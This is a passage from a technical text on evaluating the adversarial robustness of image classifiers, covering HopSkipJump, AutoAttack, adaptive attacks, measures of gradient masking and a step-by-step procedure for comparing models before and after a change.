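Region-based classification labels many random points in a small box around the image and takes a majority vote. After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded against it on 82 per cent of images within the same L∞ distance and on 93 per cent within an L2 distance of 3. With more queries it matched BPDA, the substitute-gradient attack. But random answers near the boundary made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to make the search less precise. Even a general-purpose check may need to be adapted somewhat to the defence.

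The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples is harder to interpret. At an L∞ distance of 0.3, the label-only attack HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0 per cent of images with 50,000 queries, while the iterative gradient attack succeeded on 7.4 per cent. Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly the gradient attack was run, since 20 runs of PGD with 100 steps each reduced the same design to 89.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 87.6 per cent under HopSkipJump. Some gradient masking is also plausible, because the network's first layer has flat thresholds. Even so, the network resisted both attacks on most images, so a partly hidden gradient and real L∞ robustness can occur together.

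Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. This model has no gradient. With a rounding threshold of 0.1, about 96 per cent of HopSkipJump's images were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, and the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. Using only the Boundary Attack would have made the model with the 0.5 threshold look considerably more robust than it was.

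HopSkipJump is a good first check for a hidden gradient because it needs only the model's labels. If it finds small adversarial perturbations where PGD finds none, PGD has missed them. We can conclude much less if HopSkipJump fails. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender can hinder it by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when confidence is low. Aithal and Li's noise defence stopped HopSkipJump almost completely but left the underlying network open to PGD, so a label-only test of that defence would give false reassurance.

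### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choices that evaluators often get wrong. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, an iterative attack that sets its own step size.
- APGD on a rescaled margin, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to estimate where the boundary lies and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it. Despite its full name, Fast Adaptive Boundary, it is not a label-only attack.
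- Square Attack, a score-based random search with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, so it can cross the whole allowed range in one step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

The basic form of the rescaled margin is

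$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the value is −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it, so a designer can't hide the gradient by scaling them. The targeted version in AutoAttack changes the formula slightly but keeps this property.

The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack on five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The budget is about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

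| Network | Designers' figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, rescaled margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, A | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, B | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, C | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, provably robust | 96.4% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

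No single attack was reliable on all of these networks. On network A, Square Attack was far stronger than APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but APGD with a different loss succeeded on every image. On network C, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks, and FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly.

Square Attack also beat every gradient attack on the provably robust network, by about one point. That is a warning sign of hidden gradients, and the gradient attacks did miss a few adversarial examples. But the network's robustness is real, because a mathematical proof guarantees that at least 93.32 per cent of test images have no adversarial example within the budget.

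AutoAttack probably has no label-only attack because its user already has the whole model, and a search that uses scores can get more information from each query. Label-only attacks also tend to be weaker on robust networks. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that RayS, a label-only attack, often gave accuracies that were too high, even compared with those reported by the models' own designers.

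The omission matters for models whose scores and gradients are both hard to use, such as the 8-bit network that the Boundary Attack fooled far more often than Square Attack did. RobustBench avoids much of this problem by excluding models whose gradients are generally zero. It also excludes models that give random answers and models that run an optimisation for each input.

### Attacks adapted to one defence

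AutoAttack also warns the user when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning after rerunning Square Attack on network C from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered accuracy from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent.

This is a very simple adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with exact knowledge of how the defence works. Other adaptations include dividing large logits by a constant, averaging gradients over a model's randomness and replacing a rounding step on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues consider adaptive attacks necessary in any evaluation. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, because a model is no more robust if finding the same adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

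Designers often don't attack their own defences hard enough. Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr and others broke many recent defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

Using several attacks helps, provided the evaluator combines their results image by image. If two attacks each fool half the images, the combined accuracy could be between 0 and 50 per cent, depending on how much the halves overlap, whereas the average of the two success rates would be 50 per cent regardless.

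Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, added a second network that corrects the classifier's answers. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0.00 to 43.17 per cent under Carlini–Wagner, but only from 39.01 to 39.43 per cent under AutoAttack. Under DDN, another gradient attack that looks for small L2 changes, the new model's accuracy was 10.63 per cent. DDN must therefore have fooled it on at least 75 per cent of the images on which Carlini–Wagner failed. Unless DDN was allowed larger changes, most of the improvement under Carlini–Wagner came from the attack getting worse at finding adversarial images.

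The FastAT benchmark and Pan still relied on AutoAttack in 2026. However, two-class models such as the ballot readers need an adapted attack, because AutoAttack's rescaled margin requires a third logit.

### Measuring masking directly

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* tests the warning signs on 25 CIFAR-10 networks and looks for cheaper measures of masking. One measure is the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD make for the same image. It equals 1 when the two point the same way. The table gives accuracy under each attack, at 8/255 unless stated otherwise, and the average cosine:

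| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA (scores) | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Trained with clipped weight gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
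| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

The paper classifies six of the 25 networks as masking their gradients, including the four in the middle of the table. The test with no limit identified only one of the six. SPSA beat PGD by only half a point on the interpolation and scattering networks, although AutoAttack showed that PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 30 per cent of images. SPSA led by more, two points, on a PGD-trained network that the paper classifies as sound. The clearest sign of masking was that doubling the budget hardly helped PGD on the interpolation and scattering networks.

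The FGSM-trained network passes most of the original tests because iterative attacks work well on it, and its gradient is misleading only for single-step attacks. The paper therefore adds a large gap between the success of one-step and stronger attacks as another warning sign.

The cosine is useful for comparing defended networks. Most of the published defences without signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. But the ordinary network scored as low as the FGSM-trained one, although nobody had tried to hide its gradient. The cosine measures how much the best direction changes along the way, which is not quite the same as masking. It also depends on training. A ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs instead of 100 scored 0.29, and PGD fooled both networks on every image.

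The evidence for the measure is partly circular, because the paper checks it against the difference in accuracy between FGSM and stronger attacks, and two attacks that make similar perturbations will have similar success rates. The cosine is also informative only if PGD has found a good direction. On the rippled toy model, FGSM changes the pixels by (−0.1, −0.1), while PGD that gets stuck after ten steps changes them by (−0.1, 0). The cosine is 0.71, as high as for a robust network, but both attacks miss the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.4).

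### Comparing a model before and after a change

The following procedure uses each attack to check the others:

1. Use the same test images for both models and record accuracy before any attack. If the change involves retraining, train several copies of each model, because two training runs can differ by chance.
2. Choose attacks that rely on different signals. A reasonable set is FGSM, PGD on both the cross-entropy and the margin, a score-based attack, a label-only attack, and images transferred from another model. Add an attack designed for the change itself.
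3. Measure every perturbation in the same norm. An image from an L2 attack can count towards an L∞ comparison if its largest pixel change is within the budget.
4. Plot success against ε, as Scionis and colleagues recommend. For the label-only attack, also plot the distance against the number of queries. Give the gradient attacks more steps and restarts until their results stop improving.
5. For each image, keep the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Draw one curve from these distances for each model.

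If one attack gets much worse but the combined curves stay close to each other, the change has probably disrupted that attack's signal. If the combined curve moves towards larger perturbations and several different attacks show the same shift, the boundary has probably moved away from the images. More queries or a better attack could still overturn that conclusion.

For a few networks, a proof limits how much an attack can overestimate robust accuracy. On the provably robust MNIST network, AutoAttack left 93.96 per cent accuracy, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32 per cent. The difference is only 64 of the 10,000 test images, which AutoAttack failed to break but the proof does not cover.
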